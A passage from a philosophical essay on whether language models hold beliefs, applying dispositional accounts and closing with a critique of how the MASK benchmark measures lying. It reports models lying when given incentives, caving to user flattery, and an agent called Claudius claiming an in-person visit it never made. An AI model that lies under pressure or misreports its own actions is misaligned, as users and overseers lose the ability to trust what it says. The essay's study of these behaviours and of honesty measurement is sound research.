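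*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found the same divide by testing whether models follow rules of probability. For example, the probabilities of all possible outcomes should add up to 1, and rewording a claim without changing its meaning shouldn't change its probability. Models often broke such rules across separate conversations, but the stronger models mostly kept them within a single dialogue. An instance may therefore match the stereotype of a consistent believer better than the model does. Some of this consistency may come from the instance reading its earlier answers and sticking to them, though people also remember what they have just said.

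An instance can have a belief that other instances lack because of something in its prompt, like the sentence about beer in the fridge. Such beliefs seem to be less robust than those trained into the model. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to treat the facts listed in a special part of the prompt as true. This worked better than putting the fact in an ordinary prompt, but when someone argued against the resulting belief over several turns, it gave way more easily than one the researchers had trained into the model itself. Sometimes an instance should give up a belief this easily. If it has only a user's word that there is beer in the fridge, it should drop the claim when the user says he was mistaken.

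Even within one conversation, consistent answers don't guarantee a stable belief. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a game of twenty questions in which the model secretly chooses an object and answers yes or no while the user tries to guess it. If everything the model had said so far was true of both a cat and a dog, it could switch from one to the other halfway through without contradicting any of its answers. A player who did this would be cheating, or would never have settled on an object. To find out, the user would have to stop the game at different points and ask what the object is.

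## Should the standard be different for language models?

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, the strongest models usually made decisions that fit the probabilities they stated, but every model that Sokol and colleagues tested eventually gave up an obvious truth. Which result matters more depends on how much we expect of a believer, so we need to know whether a model should face the same standard as a person, a stricter one or a looser one.

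### Four ways to change the standard

Suppose a user tells an instance of a language model that there is beer in his fridge. The instance says so when he asks, and concludes that there is beer in the house when that matters to another of his questions. These are two of the seven dispositions in the beer table. The instance can't look in the fridge, hand a guest a bottle or search the shelves, and we assume for this example that it has no silent thoughts and feels no surprise. The next table scores it with invented numbers, starting from the cut-off of 0.7 that we used for Ellen.

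| Change | What the ascriber does | The instance's score |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Counts all seven dispositions equally and requires 0.7 | 2/7 = 0.29, too low |
| Move the cut-off | Requires only 0.25 | 0.29, high enough |
| Reweight the dispositions | Counts the two that the instance has six times each | 12/17 = 0.71, high enough |
| Excuse what the system can't do | Leaves out the other five | 2/2 = 1, high enough |
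| Rewrite the stereotype | Replaces the seven with dispositions to output text, such as Schwitzgebel's five conditions for belief* | Depends on the new list |

Each change could also make the standard stricter. An ascriber might raise the cut-off to 0.9, for example, or accept no excuses.

Lowering the cut-off soon leads to contradictory beliefs. Geraldine has perhaps half of the tendencies of a mother who believes that her son smokes marijuana, and half of those of a mother who believes that he doesn't. With a cut-off of 0.25, she would count as believing both. A model that preferred waffles in half of its conversations and eggs in the other half would count as believing that each was better than the other. Some philosophers do say that Geraldine has contradictory beliefs, but because they think her mind has stored both, not because they think half a match is enough. Heavy reweighting causes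 a different problem. If we give what people say six times the weight, Juliet counts as believing in equality no matter how she marks her students' essays.

We can excuse a paralysed man for not fetching the beer because so much of the pattern remains. He still thinks about the beer, and he is disappointed when a friend finds the fridge empty. If we excused everything that a thing can't do, a recorded message saying "There's beer in the fridge" would count as a perfect match, because playing that message is all it can do. A language model has many more of the relevant dispositions than a recording, so excusing its lack of hands is more reasonable. We can also test this excuse by giving a model hands. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) describes PaLM-E, a 2023 Google system that combined a language model with a robotic arm. When someone asked it for a bag of potato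 chips from the counter, the arm could pick the bag out from among other objects.

### The case for a single standard

When we describe what people believe, Schwitzgebel's account already lets us adjust how close a match we require and how much each disposition counts, depending on the purpose of the description. It also lets us excuse failures to match, depending on the believer's circumstances. A special standard for models would therefore mean judging a model and a person differently even when they had the same dispositions and we wanted to know the same thing about them.

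A different standard for language models is hard to justify. A manager who wants to know whether a client will get her pills on time cares where the nurse or the robot will look for them, and can ignore what either of them feels, if the robot feels anything. If she is choosing a companion for a frightened client, feelings matter whether the candidate is a nurse or a robot. A single standard also lets us compare the two. If the robot thinks the pills are in the second drawer and the nurse thinks they are in the third, at least one of them is wrong. We couldn't say that they disagreed if "thinks" meant something different in each case.

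A model's inconsistency isn't in itself a reason for treating it differently, since people are inconsistent too. That was one of Schwitzgebel's reasons for accepting an imperfect match in the Paris case, and nobody concludes from Ellen's muddle about Spanish nouns that she has no beliefs. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar point about mistakes. People give many wrong answers, and he sees no obvious reason why wrong answers should undermine a model's beliefs entirely. He doesn't need a new standard to interpret a model's answers. Consistently right answers on a subject suggest a true belief, and the same wrong answer given consistently suggests a false one. When the answer changes with the wording of the question, Chalmers suggests treating the case like Schwitzgebel's in-between cases.

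But this argument shows only that lapses are compatible with belief. Models' lapses may still be more frequent than people's, or different in kind.

### How much a right answer tells us

The best argument for a stricter standard is that the dispositions in a stereotype may not occur together in a model as they usually do in people. If they don't, we can infer less about a model's other dispositions from its right answers than we can about Joe's from his.

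Suppose, to use invented numbers, that when a person answers a question correctly, each of five further dispositions holds 95 per cent of the time. If the five are independent, all of them hold about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). If each holds 70 per cent of the time for a model, all five hold only about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵), even though each one alone is more likely than not.

Independence is a strong assumption. At the other extreme, a model might have either all five dispositions or none. All five would then hold 70 per cent of the time, and finding one would guarantee the other four. If the dispositions are independent, finding one leaves only a 24 per cent chance (0.7⁴) that the other four hold. So we need to know how often a model's dispositions occur together as well as how common each one is.

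People's lapses are also easier to interpret, because many of them follow familiar patterns. The draft of Schwitzgebel's 2002 paper lists eight, including those he finds in Ellen and Geraldine. The table gives four others, along with what someone who recognises each pattern can still predict.

| Pattern | Example | What we can still predict |
|---|---|---|
| Modularised believing | A driver knows when and how far to turn the wheel to get into her driveway, but can't put it into words | She will park without trouble and explain it badly |
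| Peripheral ignorance | Pierre says in English that London is ugly but denies it in French, because he doesn't know that "Londres" is London | He will stop contradicting himself once he learns this |
| Developing beliefs | A child can use a new idea only when an adult prompts her | She will need fewer prompts as she learns |
| Partial forgetting | Schwitzgebel can recall his old Berkeley telephone number only with a prompt | He will do better with more hints |

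Schwitzgebel says that a mixed case puzzles us less the more closely it fits a familiar pattern. He thinks that if someone's dispositions varied widely in no recognisable pattern, in the extreme we would have to call it insanity.

Some of language models' lapses don't fit these patterns. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) describes how Anthropic had an instance of its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a vending machine business in the company's offices. Claudius claimed to have visited an address in person and said it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When a person says this, we can infer that he has a blazer, or that he is joking or lying. Claudius could not do any of the things that normally go with the statement.

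Chalmers describes another odd case, in which researchers altered a model called GPT-J in 2022 so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it didn't supply the tower's name when a prompt began "Rome has a tower called". This may reflect the researchers' method more than how models normally work. People who use models every day may also come to find their typical lapses, such as agreeing with a user who claims to be a friend, as familiar as a person forgetting a telephone number.

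The lapses don't justify a higher cut-off, whether or not they are familiar. An instance with all the right dispositions would match the stereotype as well as Joe does. The argument does support more testing before we ascribe a belief, because one right answer is weaker evidence from a model than from a person. If a listener who heard "believes" would expect dispositions that follow together only 17 per cent of the time, the argument also gives us a reason to take Schwitzgebel's advice and describe what the model does. How much caution we need depends on the model. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, reports were a good guide to decisions for a strong model but not for a weak one.

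The philosopher Grace Helton defends a different standard, on which a state is a belief only if its owner can revise it. She argues that people ought to revise their beliefs in response to strong evidence against them, and that nobody is obliged to do what she can't do. Language models seem to fail this standard, because talking to a model doesn't change the numbers that its developers set in training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still learn from its context. For example, a model will often answer a question about Marie Curie's nationality better after seeing the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi. They admit that other instances don't retain what one instance learns, but they point out that people forget things too. Helton's standard is strict for people as well, since it would disqualify the convictions of a person whom no evidence could persuade.

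### Minimal cognitive agents

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* argues for a more generous approach, in which we treat language models as "minimal cognitive agents" that may have beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. The argument relies on a distinction between shallow and deep mental concepts, and leaves aside whether models are conscious.

A deep concept, such as mental imagery, applies only where the right kind of mechanism is at work. By some estimates, about 4 per cent of people have aphantasia, meaning they report little or no mental imagery. Many of them still do well on mental rotation tasks, but we say that they manage without imagery, not that they have a different kind. A shallow concept, such as flying, applies whatever the mechanism. Birds, helicopters and rockets all fly, although we hesitate to say that submarines swim. Belief seems to be shallow, because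 we can say that a friend believes eating meat is wrong if she avoids meat and campaigns against animal farming, without knowing anything about her brain.

The paper also questions whether belief is a single, all-or-nothing state, even in people. Religious convictions often involve strong feelings and a sense of identity, whereas we easily pick up and drop beliefs about where we left our glasses. People with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they don't seem to connect this with their other beliefs about the world, for example by working out who made the switch and why. The paper therefore suggests placing beliefs on several scales, such as how readily they respond to evidence and how freely they combine with other beliefs in reasoning. An opinion that a language model instance forms in one conversation may involve no emotion and disappear when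 the conversation ends, but it can affect what the instance writes on almost any subject, whereas a chess computer's "belief" that its queen is in danger has no use outside the game.

Schwitzgebel also thinks that in-between cases differ along many dimensions, so he could accept most of this. Describing a model with a set of scales is more informative than a yes or no, and it doesn't require us to pretend that an instance's opinions are just like a person's. But it leaves open how close a match is enough, and a court deciding whether a chatbot lied to a customer can't answer with a set of scales. It also leaves open where belief begins, since Chalmers thinks that even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70.

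One could object that a model only plays the part of a believer, like an actor. The paper replies that we can make sense of an actor's character because the actor has real intentions. It argues that if nothing behind a model's performance had beliefs or goals, it would be hard to explain how models take in new information and cooperate with other agents while keeping consistent goals. A critic might answer that training on human writing explains this well enough. According to the paper, that explanation suited earlier models, whose tone and personality drifted, better than it suits current assistants. On Schwitzgebel's account, we would look for circumstances in which a model drops its opinions, as an actor drops the character's when he goes home.

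### Action in text, and a new agent in every session

Goldstein and Levinstein test language models against existing theories of belief rather than proposing a looser standard. They conclude that models have internal representations of the world but that the evidence about their tendencies to act is inconclusive. Still, two of their replies to sceptics would make the standard easier for a model to meet.

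Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a believer doesn't need a body, because a human who could act only through text could still have beliefs and desires. Programs that use a language model to write software already do a lot through text. They break a large task into smaller ones, edit files, run tests and try something else when a test fails. It seems natural to explain this by what the program believes about the code and what it is trying to achieve. Goldstein and Levinstein add some reservations, including that the user sets the program's goal and that each session begins with no memory of the last.

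They think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, because slightly rewording a question can change how a model behaves. One reply is that each session creates a separate agent. On this view, if one instance writes poetry on Monday and another plays chess on Tuesday, the second has no interest in poetry but does want to win. This reply keeps the same standard but applies it to the instance instead of the model. It helps with differences between conversations, but not when an instance changes its mind about Barcelona halfway through one.

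Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that a model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and may say things it doesn't believe to achieve it. Changeable answers would then be evidence of lying, not of a lack of belief. That could be right in some cases, but we would have to test it as we would test Joe's denial, by seeing whether the model's answers become consistent when it has nothing to gain by pleasing anyone. They call for more research on how far a model's strategies in games stay the same when the prompt changes.

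### Is "predicts well enough" any clearer?

Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, apply the same standard to every kind of system. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Dennett, who counts a system as a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. Roughly, a system has whichever beliefs let us predict its actions well enough.

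"Well enough" is as vague as "closely enough", but it is easier to measure. When Smolin and Wilder ask whether a model's actions have a "sufficiently coherent structure" for beliefs to be useful in predicting them, they can answer with a score. Someone still has to choose how high a score is enough and which actions to predict. A model's actions might be very predictable in decisions about screening patients and much less so when a user flatters it.

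We can also ask whether attributing beliefs to a system predicts or explains more than the best simpler description does. We could predict a thermostat by supposing that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer, but "it turns on the heating below 70 degrees" predicts it just as well. Attributing beliefs and desires is more useful for the agent that planned the Valentine's Day party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that without the goal of giving a party, there is little to connect the agent's many conversations during the day or to explain how the party took shape. This is a better question than how many dispositions a system has, but it leaves open how big the advantage has to be.

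Under the interpretationist standard, unlike Schwitzgebel's, private feelings such as the Muscovite's hidden disapproval of the purges count only if they help someone predict or explain what he does.

### Is the pot full of water?

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, prefers to ask when it is appropriate to use the word "belief" rather than whether models really have beliefs. He says the word was originally used to describe people and other animals that find things out and change what they do as a result. If you ask a friend whether a pot is full of water, she can go and look, then tell you. A simple chatbot can't, so Shanahan thinks we should use the word for it only with caveats. He doesn't object to saying loosely that ChatGPT "thinks you wrote a paper I've never heard of", since this helps people make sense of what it says next.

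Shanahan arranges systems in a hierarchy that runs from the bare language model up through chatbots, models that take in images, models that can use tools such as a web browser, and finally robots. The bare model only assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, and he finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of something so passive. Talk of belief needs fewer caveats at each step up. The programs that Goldstein and Levinstein describe are high in this hierarchy, since a program that changes its plan after a test fails has found something out and acted on it.

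This way, we don't have to excuse a chatbot for lacking eyes and hands. We can use the word with caveats now and drop the caveats as systems gain the missing abilities. But the hierarchy doesn't deal with instability. Suppose a robot looks into the pot, sees that it is full, and then agrees that it is empty because the user says friends should trust each other. The robot can find things out as Shanahan's friend does, but it would still be a poor example of a believer.

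### Changing the standard or changing the subject

A deaf woman who signs "There's beer in the fridge" matches the stereotype as well as someone who says it aloud. Nobody thinks she counts as a believer only by some special standard. A text-only model that writes "You could offer your guest one of the beers in your fridge" seems to have a version of the disposition to offer a beer, adapted to what it can do. Rewriting the stereotype to allow for such differences in ability still gives us an account of belief.

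We can check other changes to the standard by applying them to people. If a new standard gives the usual verdicts on Joe, Ellen and Geraldine, it is probably still a standard for belief. Small shifts in the cut-off and the weights pass this test, because we already make them when our purposes change. Excusing a missing ability passes if the rest of the pattern is there, as it is for the paralysed man. A cut-off fails if it is so low that Geraldine counts as believing both that her son smokes marijuana and that he doesn't.

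If Schwitzgebel is right about what "belief" ordinarily covers, dropping conscious experience from the stereotype altogether leaves a different concept, which he marks with an asterisk. Chalmers is similarly open about proposing "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind. He also thinks that several notions are close to belief, and that arguments over which is the real one are at least partly verbal.

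A stricter standard can also end up testing for something other than belief. According to *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat several features of human psychology as essential to belief. For example, evidence against a belief makes people uncomfortable, and a belief tends to grow stronger over time if left alone. Language models seem unlikely to have these features, but an alien who acted, felt and reasoned as believers do might lack them too.

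The paper compares this with research on vision. Vertebrates detect light with one type of cell, while insects and molluscs can use another. A biologist who studies vertebrate vision can treat the first type as essential, but one who studies vision in all animals can't. Both are doing good science as long as they don't confuse findings about vertebrate vision with findings about vision in general. Similarly, an experiment might show that a model lacks the human kind of belief that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe without showing that it lacks belief*.

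## Is it a practical choice to say that language models believe?

If a language model has the behavioural side of belief, we could say that it believes, that it believes*, or that it is an in-between case. Our choice would not change its tendencies. Schwitzgebel thinks that when the facts leave a classification open, we should decide by asking what matters to us. He argues for this in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2021), using examples about people.

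### Talking and walking

The chapter attacks intellectualism, the view that sincerely endorsing a statement is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it. In Saul Kripke's version, a normal English speaker who sincerely assents to a sentence on reflection believes it. Intellectualists can explain why people act against their own words by attributing the behaviour to "alief", Tamar Gendler's name for automatic reactions that can conflict with a person's beliefs. Intellectualism also fits the common idea that people easily know what they believe, since they only have to ask themselves what they think.

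Schwitzgebel's main example is Daniel, a graduate student who says that low-wage workers deserve as much respect as professors. He feels sure of it, argues for it passionately and makes a point of tipping well. But he defers to doctors and engineers without thinking, and he is condescending to the man who clears the tables. He would find it rude if a poorly dressed customer interrupted a well-dressed one, but the reverse usually wouldn't bother him. An intellectualist would say Daniel believes in equal respect. Schwitzgebel replies that a full believer must also "walk the walk", so he prefers to call Daniel an in-between case.

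Both sides agree about everything Daniel does and feels, so another fact about him wouldn't settle the dispute. Schwitzgebel compares it to asking whether a fetus is a person. You clearly are a person and a coffee mug clearly isn't, but in some cases reasonable ways of using the word give different answers, and we can choose between them. He argues that "belief" is one of the most important words in philosophy, so it should name the most important thing it plausibly could. He thinks how people generally act and react matters more than what they endorse, so "belief" should name the former, and we can call the endorsement a "judgement".

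Schwitzgebel admits that this argument depends on values and on guesses about consequences. If we told Daniel that he didn't fully believe what he was saying, he might become defensive and be less likely to change. Schwitzgebel calls that an open empirical question. In the comments on his blog post *Against Intellectualism about Belief* (2021), he also says that practical reasons should help us choose only among the ways of thinking about belief that ordinary language leaves open, without distorting how people use the word.

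The choice matters for language models because endorsing statements is what they do most. If a model's endorsements were sincere, then according to intellectualism it would have beliefs about almost every subject it can discuss. If sincerity requires a feeling of assent, we would first have to find out whether the model feels anything. On Schwitzgebel's approach, we would also ask, for example, whether a model that recommends testing software tests the software it writes.

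He points out that we use "believes" both to report what a person would say and to predict what she will do. In adults, the two usually coincide. Someone who believes that class starts at two will say so, and will turn up at two if she wants to attend. But the models that Pal and colleagues tested often bet against their own forecasts.

### Trina and Jordan

In his paper on superficialism, Schwitzgebel argues that we shouldn't reserve "belief" for minds with a particular inner structure. Suppose Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Jordan has the same tendencies to act, feel and reason, but Jordan's mind works differently inside, so somebody proposes that Jordan only "schmelieves" it. Schwitzgebel says we would then want a third word, such as "lululieve", for what Trina and Jordan have in common. We would use it more often than the other two, especially about new acquaintances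 whose inner workings we didn't know. He concludes that lululieving is what we meant, or should have meant, by "believing".

A representationalist could accept the third word and keep the other two. Jewellers call two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, "jade" because they look alike and have similar uses. Geologists distinguish them because their chemistry differs. The example of Trina and Jordan shows that we need a word like "jade" for minds, and it gives good reason to think that "belief" is already used that way in ordinary life. But it doesn't show that psychologists would be wrong to use the word more narrowly among themselves.

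The example also doesn't show that language models believe anything, because Jordan matches Trina in feelings as well as in behaviour. A robot and a nurse who both expect to find the pills in the second drawer may match only in behaviour. We could still use "believes*" for what they have in common. But Schwitzgebel also cares about silent thoughts, and his own rule is that the important word should go to the important thing. That is a reason to keep "believes" for beings that have silent thoughts.

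He nevertheless predicts that people will drop the asterisk, which is awkward to say aloud. At first they'll be speaking loosely, but eventually the loose use will seem literal, and asking whether robots really believe will seem "like a philosopher's quibble". He imagines that the word "believe" will change its meaning, and that people who want to talk about consciousness will then need other words.

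Similar changes have happened before. "Computer" once commonly meant a person who did calculations, but its meaning changed and everyone now uses it for machines. If "believe" changes like this, "robots believe things" may become true in the new sense without having been true in ours. "Believe" could also gain a second sense and keep its current one. We say that a laptop has run out of memory without supposing that it can recall experiences, and we still use "memory" for people's recollections.

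### Posłajko's unreal beliefs

The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko also thinks that we can change how we use "belief" to suit our needs. In his book *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), he argues that no deeper fact about what belief is, beyond our use of the word, prevents this. He thinks beliefs exist and that it can be true and useful to say that someone has one. But he thinks ordinary people also assume that beliefs are inner states that the mind stores and that cause what we do, and he sees no good evidence for such states. So people can be right that someone believes Trenton is the capital of New Jersey but wrong about what sort of thing her belief is.

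It sounds odd to say that beliefs exist but aren't real. Zawidzki, in *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*, describes the key idea as a distinction between arbitrary collections, which exist, and natural kinds, which are also real. Posłajko doesn't think beliefs are completely arbitrary, and compares them to heads of state. Heads of state exist, and diplomats have good reasons to group them together. But some are ceremonial figures and others near-dictators, and there is little to learn about heads of state in general. Predators, by contrast, seem to share many features besides hunting, so if we learn that an animal is a predator, we can infer more about it than that it hunts. In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, a reply to his critics, Posłajko says he would change his mind if researchers found surprising generalisations about believers.

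Posłajko doubts that they will, because people with the same belief can behave very differently. He borrows an example from the philosopher Crispin Wright, in which one person who believes that the sea is cold refuses to swim and another happily plunges in. As with Moore and Botterill's example of Napoleon, the two people will still share many inferences. But these follow from what "the sea is cold" means, so they aren't the surprising discoveries Posłajko is asking for.

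Curry objects in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)* that whatever justifies saying socially constructed beliefs exist also justifies calling them real. Posłajko answers that someone can truly be a head of state even if there is nothing more to discover about the category.

Schwitzgebel thinks the ordinary idea of belief is mixed. People do sometimes talk as if beliefs were stored causes, but they also seem willing to ascribe beliefs to imaginary creatures whose insides are quite different from ours. Saying that someone acted "because" she believed something doesn't commit us to an inner cause, since we also say that a glass broke because it was fragile. He regards everyday categories like belief as real enough, and compares them to fish. A tuna is more closely related to a cow than to a shark, so fish aren't a neat evolutionary group, but it would be strange to conclude that fish aren't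 real. The two philosophers therefore disagree less than their labels suggest, and neither expects to find something hidden inside a language model that will settle whether to call it a believer.

Posłajko is nevertheless stricter about robots. He thinks someone who rejects hidden essences still needs a way to say that a system only seems to believe, and he suggests looking at how rich its dispositions are. He imagines a cross between a chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner that answers questions, argues for its answers and steers itself towards goals someone else has set. He doubts this is enough for belief, because the robot has no plans or motivations of its own.

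Requiring a believer to have independent plans seems too strong. A severely depressed man who has stopped making plans still believes that it's Tuesday. Posłajko could reply that the man's profile is rich enough because he has other tendencies that the robot lacks, such as feeling guilty about missing work. But then the requirement is a rich enough profile overall, not independent plans in particular. Posłajko also says that we should ask both whether we can call robots believers and whether doing so would help us socially and morally. That seems right, and the answer may be different for a robot that fetches pills and one that sells insurance.

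### What we choose and what we find out

If a user asks whether a model believes that a drug is safe in pregnancy, the answer depends partly on how we decide to use the word "believes" and partly on the model.

| Question | How we answer it |
|---|---|
| Does "believes" require conscious experience? | By choosing, within the limits of ordinary usage |
| How much does it matter that the model gives way when users flatter it? | By choosing, given what the user wants to know |
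| How close must the match be? | By choosing, though a very low cut-off lets in contradictory beliefs |
| How often does the model give way? | By testing it |
| Does it warn a pregnant patient about the drug without a reminder? | By testing it |
| Is it conscious? | By finding out, if anyone can |

Once we have made the choices in the first three rows, we can't choose the rest. If we adopt Schwitzgebel's five conditions for belief* and the model denies that the drug is safe in half of its answers, it doesn't believe* that the drug is safe, even if it would be useful to say that it does. So we can discover that a model believes* the drug is safe, even though we chose the standard it had to meet.

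Developers can choose a model's dispositions in another sense, by training it, but that changes the model, just as teaching Ellen about *anarquista* would change her. Deciding what "believe" means does not affect whether a model is conscious.

Someone might object that this makes the claim trivial, because people choose the meaning of every word. In 2006, astronomers voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, though Pluto itself had not changed. If calling language models believers is a choice only in that sense, we learn nothing specific about language models by saying that it is a choice.

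The objection is partly right, because the argument doesn't apply only to minds. But it confuses choosing a word with choosing a grouping. If we had used the word "gold" for silver, the same lumps of metal would still belong together. Schwitzgebel claims that in some cases, including Daniel's, the facts don't determine how we should group things. That claim could be false. If psychologists found that everyone who believes something shares a kind of inner state, and that this state explained many surprising facts about them, it would be much less reasonable to treat the choice as open. Someone who thinks the evidence for stored representations is already good enough should reject Schwitzgebel's claim as false, not as trivial.

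If we say that a language model believes things, it also becomes natural to say that it can know things, disagree with us and lie.

A second objection is that convenience is the wrong kind of reason for a claim about minds. A woman who would be happier if her husband were faithful has a reason to hope that he is, but her preference is not evidence that he is. Similarly, it would be convenient for a care home if its residents' companion robots were fond of them, but that is not evidence that the robots are.

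This is a good objection to letting convenience decide anything in the bottom half of the table. It doesn't work against the top half, because no evidence about the robot could show whether "believes" should require consciousness. There we can only compare what the different uses of the word would do for us.

In practice, though, people may not keep the two halves apart. A care home might say that its robot "knows" when a resident is lonely, as a handy way to describe the robot's behaviour. The resident's daughter might conclude that the robot minds her mother's loneliness. That would be a reasonable conclusion about a nurse, but the robot's behaviour doesn't support it. If people drop the asterisk, this mistake will be easy to make until everyone is used to the new meaning. Schwitzgebel's prediction may be right, and the change may still be bad for people like her. He gives practical reasons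 for the change, but nobody has measured whether it would help people more than it would mislead them.

### Can a model lie?

The people who make this choice may also have a stake in it. A company might like to say in its advertising that its model "knows" medicine, but say that the model has no beliefs when someone accuses the model of lying. If lying means saying what one believes to be false, a model with no beliefs could not lie.

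Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, had to decide what to count as a model's belief in order to measure lying. Many benchmarks (standard sets of tests for comparing models) that developers described as tests of honesty only measured whether answers were correct. But a model that sincerely gets the poverty rate wrong isn't lying, so Ren and colleagues compared what a model says under pressure with what it says without it.

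Their 1,500 examples mostly concern checkable facts, such as that 11.4 per cent of people in the United States were poor in 2020. In each example, one prompt gives the model an incentive to say something false, perhaps in a press statement or a grant proposal. In most examples, the researchers also ask about the same fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree, they treat that answer as the model's belief. If the model's statement under pressure contradicts that belief, they count a lie. Their definition of lying also requires an intention to make someone accept the statement as true, but they built this into the scenarios instead of checking for it. They don't count a lie if the model dodges the question under pressure or its neutral answers disagree. A second language model classified the answers, and the final verdicts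 matched human labels in 86.4 per cent of 150 examples.

The main honesty score is the percentage of examples in which the model doesn't lie, so a model can score well by having few beliefs. The table compares a very small model with one of the strongest from early 2025. The first two rows are Ren and colleagues' figures, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
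|---|---|---|
| States its belief under pressure | 13.9% | 47.6% |
| Lies | 13.1% | 26.6% |
| Evades the question or has no belief | 73.0% | 25.8% |
| Honesty score (100% minus lies) | 86.9% | 73.4% |
| Lies as a share of the first two rows | 49% | 36% |

The small model has the better honesty score, but it lied more often when each model had a belief and gave a definite answer. Ren and colleagues noticed the problem. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had lower honesty scores. When the researchers left out the cases without a belief, the relationship weakened, and it disappeared on a stricter measure that counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts.

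The standard for belief can change a model's honesty score even when its answers stay the same. Suppose we test a model on 100 facts, and under pressure it contradicts four out of ten of the beliefs we ascribe to it. If we ascribe beliefs about 80 of the facts, it lies 32 times and scores 68 per cent. If we require steadier answers to neutral questions and ascribe only 50 beliefs, it lies 20 times and scores 80 per cent. If we say that language models have no beliefs, it scores 100 per cent.

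Ren and colleagues' standard is close to intellectualism, since it identifies a model's belief with the answer the model gives when it isn't under pressure. On Schwitzgebel's approach, the model's answers under pressure are also part of its profile. We can excuse false answers under pressure if the rest of the pattern comes back when the pressure stops, as it does for Joe when the gunman leaves. Ren and colleagues found some evidence that this happens with GPT-4o. They asked it, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether it had just lied, and its answers agreed with their verdicts 83.6 per cent of the time. So "lied" seems a fair description of most of those cases. The word would be less fair for a model that gave its neutral answer only in the laboratory and the false one whenever a customer had something to gain, because the neutral answer would then be a small part of what it tends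 to say.

The test also checks only one statement per example. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) found that when a language model read the whole exchange, it often identified lies in examples that MASK had labelled honest, because the tested model had lied about something else. The paper considers this less serious when researchers use MASK to compare models, as Ren and colleagues did, than when they use it to identify individual lies.

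Newer models have done better on the same test. *Lies We Can See* (2026) ran the public part of MASK on twelve models that accept both images and text, and found high honesty scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Both were about average at playing the imposter in a game that rewards deceiving the other players. The paper treats this as one exploratory result, and an honest person can also be good at such games.

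Developers have used scores like these to make decisions. xAI (2025), which develops the Grok models, published a risk management framework in August 2025. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, its test for releasing a model was a dishonesty rate below 50 per cent on MASK. The post's complaint is that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe. Whether a model passes also depends on the standard for belief. Grok 2, which lied in 63 per cent of Ren and colleagues' examples, would have failed, while Llama 3.2 1B would have passed easily, partly because it had so few steady opinions to contradict. xAI (2026) published a newer framework in June 2026, so the test may have changed.

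A developer's interests can influence this choice even if the developer is honest. A developer who sincerely thinks that belief requires great consistency will report fewer lies than one who doesn't. Outsiders can correct for this by applying their own standard, if the developer also reports how often the model's neutral answers agreed and how often it dodged the question. They can also ask the developer to use one standard throughout, so that it doesn't claim that its model has too few beliefs about medicine to lie about it while advertising that the model knows medicine.
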